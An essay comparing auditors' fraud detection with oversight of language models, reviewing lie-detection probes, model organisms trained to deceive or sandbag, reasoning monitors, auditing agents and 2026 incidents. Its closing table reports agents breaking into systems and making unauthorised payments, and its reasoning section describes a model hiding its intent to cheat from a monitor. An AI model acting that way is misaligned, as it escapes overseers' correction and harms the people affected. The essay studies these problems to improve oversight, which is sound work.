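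Uneven detection does more damage. Suppose 10% of both large and small companies commit fraud, but the SEC catches 40% of the frauds at large companies and only 10% at small ones. Then 4% of large companies and 1% of small ones will be labeled as fraudulent. A program trained on these labels will treat large companies as four times as risky, although size makes no difference. Testing it on later SEC cases will not expose the mistake, because the same enforcement habits produced the test labels.

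It is hard to measure how uneven the real labels are, because that would require a list of the frauds that escaped detection. An agency with limited staff may well prefer cases with large losses or clear evidence. A program trained on those cases may then learn, in part, what makes a fraud noticeable to enforcers, and do worst on the well-hidden frauds that investigators most need help finding.

Using the program could make the labels worse. If regulators investigate only the companies it flags, they will mostly find the kinds of fraud it already recognises, and these will become its next training cases. This resembles the doctor with the unwashed hands, except that the program affects only which frauds people find. Gronewald and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem in a test on an invented ledger, where reviewers' feedback mainly helped a detector find more anomalies of the same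 types.

Thorough investigations of randomly chosen companies would give much better labels, but they would be expensive. Finding 30 frauds would take about 300 investigations if one company in ten is fraudulent, and about 6,000 if one in 200 is.

Kahneman and Klein list conditions for replacing human judgment with an algorithm, including a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases and little risk that changing circumstances will make the algorithm obsolete. They recommend algorithms for approving personal loans, where defaults are also fairly rare. A bank learns whether each borrower repays, though not whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Fraud detection has no measure as reliable as repayment, and managers who learn what the program looks for can change how they cheat.

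### What machines do better

Kahneman and Klein describe a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared people's judgments with those of formulas or other mechanical methods. The mechanical methods did better in 63 studies, people did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. The mechanical methods' advantage comes largely from weighting cues consistently, whereas people weight weak cues differently from one case to the next.

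In a 1970 study, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted a separate formula to the diagnoses each of 29 clinicians had made from personality tests. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. A program that imitated a good auditor might outperform that auditor in the same way. But it would also copy any consistent reluctance to suspect clients, because imitation removes only a person's inconsistent errors.

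A program's owner can also choose its threshold, whereas an auditor can't reliably decide to be 10% more suspicious. Suppose a program has a sensitivity of 1.11, the same as the auditors with the note, and its owner sets the threshold so that it flags only one honest company in 1,000. Since *z*(0.001) is −3.09, *z*(*h*) is 1.11 − 3.09 = −1.98, which means a hit rate of 2.4%. Among the 10,000 companies, it would flag about ten honest ones and one fraudulent one. Precision would rise to about 11%, but the program would miss about 49 of the 50 frauds. Catching more of them without flagging more honest companies would require better evidence.

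Even when a program raises the alarms, the people who use it may still worry about losing a promotion or displeasing a client, and they may raise its threshold after a run of fruitless alerts. Developers could also make a program reluctant to raise alarms by penalizing it in training for every alert that finds nothing, much as supervisors do with their staff. Kahneman and Klein add that people tend to become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge, so an auditor may take the lack of an alert as proof that nothing is wrong.

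### Artificial cases

Artificial cases could supply the feedback that real audits lack. Researchers can plant false entries in a ledger or stage a theft, then tell the auditor or the program immediately whether each judgment was right. They know about every fraud, including any that everyone missed, and can make fraud as rare as they like.

According to *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, audit firms routinely teach scepticism with cases that contain misstatements. Trainees therefore learn to expect that suspicion will uncover a misstatement, though in real audits it usually doesn't. Adding many cases of honest companies with odd records would teach them that most red flags have innocent explanations. It would also let supervisors practise rewarding enquiries that were justified but found nothing.

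It is much less certain that invented frauds resemble real ones. Their inventors can draw only on their own ideas and on detected frauds, so the cases may leave out the same well-hidden schemes as the SEC's labels. A detector may also learn signs of how researchers made the cases, such as the never-used account numbers that gave away most of the planted entries in Gronewald and colleagues' largest ledger. It can then score very well on invented frauds but fail on real ones.

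One way to check whether artificial cases resemble real frauds is to train a detector only on artificial cases and test it on real frauds discovered later. Even a good result would not show whether the detector can catch frauds that nobody has found. Developers face a similar doubt about model organisms, which are language models deliberately trained to have a known bad behaviour. These may not resemble a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it.

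## Reading a language model's reasoning and internal activity

A fraud examiner has to infer what a finance director was thinking from records, answers and demeanour, which gives only weak cues to lying. The overseer of a language model has two further kinds of evidence. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and the overseer can read it. The overseer can also record the model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and producing a reply. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compares activations to human brain activity because activations carry a lot of information that is hard to read.

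Activations contain signs of lying. In Goyal, Cen and Ho's *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), small neural networks learned to detect lies by four language models. The researchers first gave the networks only the models' replies, then word probabilities, and then activations from more and more layers. Access to a single layer of activations was crucial, while more data and computing power helped modestly. However, more access did not always help the networks detect kinds of lies they had not trained on, which is usually what an overseer who suspects a new model needs to do.

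### How a linear probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them through a series of layers. At each layer it represents a token as a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called the activation vector *h*. A linear probe usually applies logistic regression to this vector, just as the F-score does to accounting figures. It has a weight for each number and gives the token a score of

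σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*).

Here *w*·*h* is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. Researchers record activations while the model processes text labelled honest or dishonest, then choose the *w* and *b* that best separate the two.

Suppose a model has only three activations per token, and training has produced the weights *w* = (1, −2, 0.5) and *b* = −1. The probe would score a reply of three tokens like this:

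| Token | Activations *h* | *w*·*h* + *b* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0.5, 1) | 2 − 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 2 | (3, −0.5, 0) | 3 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 3 | 0.95 |
| 3 | (1, 0, 2) | 1 − 0 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 0.73 |

The average, 0.77, is the score for the whole reply. To decide whether that score should raise an alarm, researchers run the probe on a large set of ordinary replies that they assume are honest, then set the threshold so that only 1% of them score above it. If that threshold is 0.70, the probe flags the reply. If a different set of honest replies had put the threshold at 0.80, the same reply would have passed. Setting the threshold this way requires no examples of lies, but it works only if honest replies in real use score much like the ones used to set it.

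### Detecting lies that researchers ordered

Early lie detectors for language models did well on lies that researchers had told the model to produce. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) asked the model a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and fed the answers into a logistic regression, without using the model's activations. A detector trained only on GPT-3.5's lies about factual questions also worked on other models and on lies in a sales conversation.

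Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, used activations instead. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, trained one of their probes by telling a model to be honest or dishonest and placing the same true scientific statements after both instructions. They left out the end of each statement, presumably so that the probe would learn from the model's state before the statement turned out true or false. Because the statements were identical, only the instruction could account for a difference in activations.

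On a set of role-play scenarios, this method had a hit rate of 73.2% at a target false-alarm rate of 1%, well below the 96% first reported. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), which repeated the work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), could reproduce the 96% only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The code set the threshold so that 1% of all the tokens in the honest replies scored above it. It should have averaged the token scores within each reply, then set the threshold so that 1% of the honest replies scored above it. The 73.2% figure comes from making that correction.

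For example, suppose 98 of 100 honest replies are 100 tokens long and score low throughout, while the other two are five tokens long and score high. The short replies supply only 10 of the 9,810 tokens, or 0.1%, so they hardly affect a threshold based on tokens. But both would set off the alarm, making the false-alarm rate 2% instead of 1%.

If one reply in 1,000 were a lie, the correction would lower the probe's precision from about 9% to 7% but raise the share of lies it missed from 4% to 27%. The correction would therefore matter much more to an overseer relying on the probe to clear a model than to one using it to choose replies for a closer look.

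Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) then built *Liars' Bench*, a collection of lies and honest replies from open models, which anyone can download. Some models lied because of a prompt and others because of their training. According to Cooney and colleagues, both the probe and the unrelated questions did little better than guessing in many of these settings. Goyal and colleagues report that detectors failed especially when the transcript alone did not reveal the lie.

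Some of the failures may come from bad labels. In one part of the collection, a model answered multiple-choice questions about dangerous science after reading that a correct answer would cause harm. The researchers counted a wrong answer as a lie if the model answered the question correctly in harmless settings. For one of the models in the collection, Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key. It disagreed with the key in 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. Manual checks suggested that about a third of the questions had a wrong or ambiguous key. A detector that correctly recognised an honest answer could therefore be marked as missing a lie.

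### Models trained to lie

A model that learned during training to deceive may differ internally from one that is following an instruction to lie. Researchers have no good examples of highly capable models strategically lying about their own goals, so they test detectors on model organisms.

These models may not be lying either. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement by a model that believes the opposite. If developers train a model to say that the sky is green, it may come to believe this, or it may just produce the words when asked. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. One family was built to underperform on tests, and its creators had said that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging."

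Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new model organisms from two of Alibaba's Qwen models. One kind invented academic citations when asked about AI safety, another deliberately made mistakes on maths questions only when they were in English, and a third treated every user as a woman while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. For each behaviour, they wrote instructions describing it and collected the original model's reasoning and replies to about 2,000 questions under those instructions. They had GPT-5.5 tidy up the results, then trained the model on them with the instructions removed.

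The researchers checked that a model believed something about the user's gender by giving it tasks where the belief mattered but nobody asked about it. One task was to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The newer Qwen organisms acted on the trained belief in 78% of such tasks and the older ones in 60%. No model would reach 100%, since many of the tasks can be done without assuming a gender. An earlier organism from another team, also trained to treat users as women, assumed they were men 23% of the time.

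The researchers tested four detectors. The first was Goldowsky-Dill's type of probe, and the second was the set of unrelated questions. The third, which they designed, asked the model "did you lie in the last message?" and applied a probe to the activations at the word "yes" or "no". Those activations might reveal a lie even if the model denies lying. The fourth was a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the model's written reasoning along with its reply.

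The table gives median results for the three detectors that do not read the reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of honest replies that a detector passes, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
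| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On the trained organisms, the probe on the reply still scored a random lie higher than a random honest reply three times out of four. Its balanced accuracy was close to guessing because the researchers had set the threshold on ordinary text, and it was wrong for these conversations. Adjusting the threshold would help, but to do that an overseer would need replies from the suspect model, on the suspect subject, that they already knew to be honest.

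The detectors seem to have failed for different reasons. When the researchers instructed a Qwen model with no special training to hide what it knew about the user's gender, the probe on the reply and the detector based on unrelated questions already scored close to chance, so they apparently never worked on this kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the instructed model and did worse only on the trained ones, so the training probably caused its decline.

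The judge was the most accurate method on the trained organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the test was skewed in its favour because the researchers had kept only conversations in which the model's reasoning revealed the hidden belief. This is like testing a search for incriminating e-mails only on executives who wrote some. Even so, the judge scored lower than it did on prompted lies by the two original Qwen models (0.95 and 0.97).

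When researchers told 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters to lie, all four detectors tended to do better on the more capable models. But the researchers did not ask the models to evade detection or train them against the detectors, so the result is weak evidence of how well the detectors would work on a capable model that is trying to hide something.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two uses for such detectors. A developer might use an alarm as one reason among several to investigate, or might treat silence as strong evidence that a model has no hidden goal. A calculation with an invented starting point shows how far the second use is from working. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is lying when it denies having a hidden goal, and that each probe's false-alarm rate is 1%. A balanced accuracy of 0.65 then implies a hit rate of 31%, and silence from the probe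 lowers the chance of a lie only to

0.1 × 0.69 / (0.1 × 0.69 + 0.9 × 0.99) = 7.2%.

The probe with a balanced accuracy of 0.52 lowers the chance only to 9.6%. The best single-layer probe on GLM 5.1, a much larger model, reached 0.91 on prompted lies, which would lower the chance to 1.9%. That would be useful evidence if anyone could show that the probe works equally well on lies the model learned in training.

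### What the probes respond to

A probe finds whatever separates the two groups in its training data, which may not be honesty. In Goldowsky-Dill's training data, for example, one group of statements followed an instruction to be dishonest, so the probe could have learned to recognise the instruction rather than dishonesty.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested this by telling three models to role-play 15 personas with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of the dictatorship in George Orwell's *1984*. For each persona, the models answered about 100 yes-or-no questions on which its beliefs conflicted with the facts, both in character and as ordinary assistants. After automatic and manual checks, 8,916 replies remained.

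The researchers tested eight earlier probes, and most could distinguish the persona's false replies from the assistant's true ones. But every false reply followed a persona instruction and every true one followed "You are a helpful assistant", so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. They therefore placed both the false and the true replies after the persona instruction and ran the probes again.

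They also built tests in which the truth went together with something unusual. In the compliance test, a model might have to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The probe then had to compare "(13)", which is true but disobeys the formatting instruction, with "[11]", which is false but obeys it. These are the AUCs for some of the probes on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe was trained on | Replies after different instructions | Both replies after the persona instruction | Compliance test |
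|---|---|---|---|
| True statements after orders to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false statements of simple facts | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Simple facts, plus orders to answer wrongly (new probe) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

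An AUC of 0.33 is worse than guessing. It means the probe rates a false reply as more honest than a true one about two times in three. The compliance results are even worse, with every probe in the table except the new one usually rating the correct sum in the wrong brackets as the dishonest answer. Training teaches models both to tell the truth and to follow instructions, so the two often go together, and a probe meant to detect lying can easily detect disobedience instead.

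This matters for an overseer because a deceptive model might be following instructions, such as an operator's order to hide a product's faults. The overseer might miss that deception, and might also get a false alarm from a model that refuses an order to mislead a customer.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe partly on examples in which the model was instructed to give the wrong answer, so obeying meant saying something false. Its perfect score on the compliance test is therefore unsurprising. Its score of 0.98 on the personas is better evidence, because the training data contained no personas. But the researchers did not test the probe on models trained to lie, and other misleading patterns may exist that nobody has thought to remove. On Google's Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the compliance test and two similar ones but only 0.17 when both replies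 followed the persona instruction, so something other than the three suspected patterns must have misled it.

### Belief and intent in a language model

Von Klinski and colleagues count the false statements of a model playing a flat-earther as lies because they contradict what the model says as an ordinary assistant, and because they may mislead a user whatever their cause. Someone who thinks that an actor doesn't lie on stage would disagree, and would say that some of the probes were right not to flag these statements as lies.

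Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all at Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such disputes are the main obstacle to progress. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. To test a detector, researchers need replies that they can confidently label. To label a reply deceptive, they must show that the model believed one thing and intended to convey another. Smith and colleagues identify three reasons why this is hard.

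A prompt can change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to abandon the claim. If the prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake. Researchers who label a statement a lie because the model said something different in another conversation assume that its belief stayed the same.

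A model may also treat the situation as fiction. In one scenario from MASK, a widely used honesty test, the model is a secret service agent who has to answer the President's questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured the President that everything was secure, which counts as dishonest in the test. But it wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and calm expression. When the researchers showed the model prompts from MASK and asked who had probably written them, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. It is at least doubtful that the model was trying to fool anybody.

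Misleading behaviour can be a reflex. An opossum plays dead without considering what predators think, unlike a poker player, who bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. Smith and colleagues describe a model that learned to assess loan applications from data biased against certain nationalities. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the model's summaries, and the model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically instead. The summaries would look the same whether the model planned to hide its reasons from the monitor or training simply reinforced harsher wording for some applicants.

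Fraud investigators also have to infer belief and intent, but people are easier to interpret than language models. Smith and colleagues describe a triangle of beliefs, desires and actions, in which knowing any two helps to predict the third. At the garden-furniture company, the auditor could see what the managers had recorded and knew they wanted to keep their loan. If the surplus stock turned up in the warehouse, the auditor could infer that the managers knew the sales were false.

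A language model's goals and beliefs are often hard to establish, because researchers disagree about what goals a model has, if any, and its beliefs can change with a few words in the prompt. In an ordinary conversation, its only actions are statements, so it does nothing else that could contradict them. Smith and colleagues therefore see more promise in studying agents, which edit files and run programs as well as making statements. If an agent deletes a test and then reports passing it, the deletion is evidence against the report.

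Confessions are also less useful from a language model than from a person, because a model may confess falsely just because it was asked. People make false confessions too, but rarely for that reason. At WorldCom, Myers's admission that he had no support for the entries largely settled the matter. When Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B, without any special training, 22 questions about its goals and training, it falsely admitted to having a hidden objective and gave three other false confessions. On questions about four specific bad habits that it had not been trained to have, it confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

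An overseer can repeat an event, which is a great advantage over a fraud examiner. An auditor cannot rerun last year without the loan condition to see whether the managers still invent sales, but an overseer can give a model the same task hundreds of times, changing only who benefits or who is watching, and see whether the false statement disappears. If a model hides a mistake only from people who could punish it, the behavior is less likely to be a simple reflex. The method is not conclusive, because each change to the prompt may also change what the model believes or make the scenario look more like a test.

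To label a model organism's statement as a lie, researchers need another way to find out what the model believes, which is itself a form of lie detection. Every confirmed lie in a test is therefore one that somebody could already detect. Programs that learn from SEC cases have the same weakness, because their data omits the best-hidden frauds.

The argument is weaker if the detector only has to prompt further investigation. An auditor can order a stock count without proving that anyone meant to deceive, and a probe that responds to general misbehaviour could similarly prompt a closer look. Smith and colleagues accept that imperfect detectors can be useful. Their objection applies mainly to expensive decisions, such as stopping a model's release, based only on the detector's output.

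### Monitoring written reasoning

Written reasoning avoids some of these difficulties, because a model that writes that it will mislead the user has stated its intent. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this an opportunity for AI safety but warned that it was imperfect and might not last. Seeing the reasoning can make a judge much more accurate. In Cooney and colleagues' study, the judge's balanced accuracy was mostly above 0.9 on prompted lies by the more capable models that reason before answering. It was 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which does not write out its reasoning. With only the reply to go on, the judge did about as well as people do with a stranger's statement.

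In 2025, reading the reasoning was a sensible way to look for complex deception, because models had to write down their steps to carry out a complicated plan. Smith and colleagues warned that this could change if models became able to do more of the work internally, wrote in a disguised form, or stopped reasoning in ordinary language. They also pointed out that researchers who label lies only from written reasoning will count any deception that doesn't appear there as honest. A detector tested against those labels could score perfectly while missing every deception that a reader of the reasoning would miss.

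Smith and colleagues note that developers may themselves teach a model to obscure its reasoning if its rewards in training depend on what it writes there. Baker and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* when they penalised a model for written reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but hid its intent, much as some managers in the University of Alabama's study reacted to strategic auditors by hiding their fraud better. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers not to strongly reward or penalise a model for its written reasoning during training.

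That advice makes it hard for the overseer to act when the reasoning reveals a bad intention. The obvious response is to train the model not to have the intention, but training directly on the reasoning may remove only the evidence of it. An auditor has the same difficulty after telling a client exactly which entries looked suspicious.

Reasoning may also become less informative without any penalty. Smith and colleagues report that the amount of work a model can do internally before producing each token was already increasing in 2025. If this increase helps make models more capable, developers cannot easily avoid the problem.

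Tests of the newest models support the same conclusion. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The institute has tracked the properties that monitorability depends on in its pre-release tests of models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

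A model may skip a step in its written reasoning because it no longer needs to write it down, as a practised accountant adds small numbers without paper. These findings therefore do not mean that the newest models are hiding more, but the overseer loses the same information whatever the reason.

### Translating activations into text

If a model writes down less of its reasoning, its activations become more important. A probe can detect only what it was trained to detect, such as whether a reply is a lie, and an investigator often doesn't know what to look for. Anthropic has therefore developed a way to translate activations into ordinary language.

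*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy is trained to turn an activation vector into a written description, and the other to rebuild the vector from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt vector is to the original, the greater the reward for both. This is the same principle as the autoencoder that compresses and rebuilds journal entries, except that the compressed version is text that a person can read.

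Producing these descriptions requires no labelled lies, which avoids much of the difficulty of training a probe. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, some of the descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested, although it had not said so. This helps an overseer, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

However, the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even understandable to people. The second copy only has to rebuild the vector, so training could in principle produce wording that makes this possible but misleads a reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their findings about Claude Opus 4.6 with other methods. An overseer who cannot check a description another way is in much the same position as an auditor with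 an unconfirmed tip.

Developers already use activations to monitor their models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, ahead of a model that reviews the agent's work. Lindsey writes that the Anthropic team studying the inner workings of models has shifted from trying to understand them fully to research likely to help safety within 18 months. One reason is the concern that models' written reasoning will reveal less, which makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations.

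## AI systems that investigate other AI systems

Probes and written reasoning each supply one kind of evidence about a language model. Somebody still has to decide what to look for, choose the questions and judge when the answers justify a report, as Cooper's team did at WorldCom. Developers now give part of this work to AI agents. Researchers test these agents by planting a fault in a model and checking whether the agents find it.

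### How an alignment audit proceeds

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) describe a successful investigation of a model they had trained to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, treat everybody else normally, and not admit this. The auditor was a language model that could chat with the target and use one extra tool.

Auditors rarely exposed the fault through chat alone. When an auditor asks for comments on a research plan, the target answers normally unless the auditor happens to mention working at Anthropic. The tool made the target write the user's side of a conversation. A model that does this tends to imitate the users it saw in training, and the target wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

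That small oddity could have meant nothing. The auditor guessed that the target treated users differently depending on where they worked, and tested this by posing as users from different AI companies. The target favoured Anthropic's researchers. A model that flattered everyone would have praised them all, so the comparison could have disproved the guess, just as the stock count could have at the garden-furniture company.

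Auditors with more access can also search the target's training data, or inspect its activations for concepts that seem out of place, before questioning it again. They drop or revise the hypotheses that fail and report the rest.

### Human teams and the first auditing agents

Samuel Marks and colleagues tested human auditors in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking and to keep that goal secret. Reward hacking means earning high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing what the developers want. Four teams who did not know the goal then investigated, and three found it. Goyal and colleagues report that the successful teams had access to the model's weights (the numbers that define it) and its training data, while the team that failed could only send prompts and read replies. Because only one team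 had such limited access, it may have failed through bad luck rather than poor access. But the result agrees with Dyck and colleagues' finding that inside information made people more likely to expose fraud.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI agent working alone in the same game found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, and it sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways that a person would not. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. That is about the rate expected from making four independent attempts and always recognising the right answer among them (1 − 0.87⁴ = 43%).

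The researchers had also used this game while developing the agents, so the rates may be too high. Two other agents had narrower jobs. One wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had specified, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. The other held hundreds of probing conversations and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but it left a person to read many suspicious transcripts. The agents were thus much better at checking a suspicion they were given than at forming one themselves. Grazioli's loan officers had the same weakness, since most of them never considered deception.

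### What AuditBench measured

Researchers can learn little about auditing in general from a single hidden goal, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 model organisms from Llama 3.3 70B. These covered 14 behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations about AI safety, and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, some models learned from example conversations and others from 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour.

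Many of these models confessed when asked, which a capable deceiver would not do. The researchers therefore used a program to try to extract confessions, rewrote the revealing replies, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. For half of the models, the training also penalised the original confessions, which made those models more secretive. There were 56 models in total, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two teaching methods, and two kinds of secrecy training.

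The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. After a fixed amount of work, it listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the investigation counted as successful if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools, so every figure below is based on 896 investigations.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
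| None | 35.5% |
| Having the target continue a piece of raw text, with a helper model writing the texts | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's turns, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the target's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester that holds conversations with the target | 30.9% |
| Shifting the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

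Without the helper, the first three tools gave success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than chat alone. The investigators used them badly. They never tried text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When they could choose the first words of a reply, they often picked words that the target would have used anyway. This is direct evidence that these agents had little skill at choosing revealing questions, which a good investigator needs. The helper made up for this mostly by trying many different prompts at once.

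Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that learned from documents and had the milder secrecy training, compared with 22.2% on models that learned from conversations and had the stricter training. On that hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Tools that read or alter activations followed the same pattern. They raised the agent's success rate on the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9% but made it slightly less successful on the more secretive models. Such tools were essential in Anthropic's earlier game, though the agents there could also search the training data. Nobody knows which kind of target a dangerous model would resemble, so it is safer to rely on the lower figures.

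Every target had a hidden behaviour, so these results give hit rates but no false-alarm rate. Even a successful report could contain nine wrong guesses, though this matters little if developers use the guesses only to choose what to test next.

Uncertainty about what model organisms believe is also less serious here than in tests of lie detectors, because an audit looks for behaviour, and researchers can check that the model shows it. Cooney and colleagues add that a model could probably have a harmful goal without being aware enough of it to report it. An audit of its behaviour might catch such a model even though a perfect lie detector would clear it.

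### Clues that the agents saw and misread

Sheshadri and colleagues also examined why the agents failed. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that contained the expected test answers and presenting it as a complete solution. A tool that lists the concepts active inside a model pointed the agents to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but they kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

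An auditor who reasoned from motive might have done better. A model whose goal is to pass tests has no need to cheat on problems it can solve, so an auditor would learn more by giving it problems it can't solve honestly. The garden-furniture auditor reasoned the same way from the loan condition to the invented sales. AuditBench is a limited test of this skill, though, because many of its behaviours are habits with no obvious purpose, such as growing more cheerful as a conversation goes on. Petri's reports described that rising enthusiasm directly, but the agents misread it as an attempt to please the user.

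Extra evidence sometimes drew the agents away from better lines of enquiry. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target roughly a third as often as agents without them, and half of them used those questions to test ideas from Petri, such as a wish to avoid shutdown. The tool that pushed targets towards honesty did the most damage, because it made them admit to faults they did not have and the agents followed up these false confessions.

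The agents could follow up a small inconsistency when a tool showed it to them. One target was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing particular laws. With chat alone, the agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs on one version of the model. When it also had the list of active concepts, which included AI governance and criticism of government, it kept questioning the target about policy and found the bias in 8 of 16 runs.

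### A person reading the transcripts

Unlike AuditBench, an experiment at Anthropic included harmless models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work and used two harmless versions for comparison. They did not train the saboteurs to hide. An automated agent tested the models in about 2,100 conversations. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge which models were saboteurs.

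The researcher classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the guilty models and below 50% for the harmless ones. One harmless model had raised suspicion by giving a clearly false report when acting as a monitor, but the researcher looked for further evidence, found none, and dropped the suspicion. Language models in earlier tests seldom did this.

Working alone, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had nearly always recognised the sabotage in individual conversations, but the evidence disappeared when it combined its results into average scores and an overall summary. Suppose 2,000 conversations are scored out of 10 for misconduct, and all but ten score 2. If those ten score 10, they raise the average by only 0.04, which nobody would notice, but they stand out if someone sorts the list by score. Polanyi's account of skill would predict this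 failure to connect the parts of a task.

The researcher's advantage may not have been deep, since much of it came from reading the highest-scoring conversations, which software could also do. The harmless models were also unusually erratic, and the agent would have caught the saboteurs on its own if it had compared them with the released version of Sonnet 4.5. With only five models, random guessing would classify them all correctly one time in 32. The experiment shows that this kind of audit can catch a saboteur that does not hide, which is a much easier target than most of the models in AuditBench.

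### How misconduct by AI agents came to light

In 2026 several companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into real systems or taken other actions that nobody had authorised. OpenAI set up a public list of such cases after its agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The first six reports under its new disclosure framework appeared in September, according to Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. These are some of the cases from OpenAI and Anthropic:

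| What happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| Claude models entered outside systems during security tests (three incidents) | Anthropic searched about 141,000 old transcripts |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 did the same in January 2026 | In August, Anthropic came across transcripts that its search had missed while collecting material for an outside evaluator |
| Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people in 9 of 43 test runs | AISI, which ran the test, reported it |
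| An OpenAI model made a payment from somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet on 26 June | OpenAI discovered it in September |
| OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki forum | Reuters reported it |

Later review found most of these cases, and outsiders revealed two of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) responds to a report that the institute had already published. MacDonald (2026) notes in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that OpenAI had not disclosed the forum incident. Outsiders matter here as tips do in fraud investigations, though a list of known cases again omits any that everyone missed.

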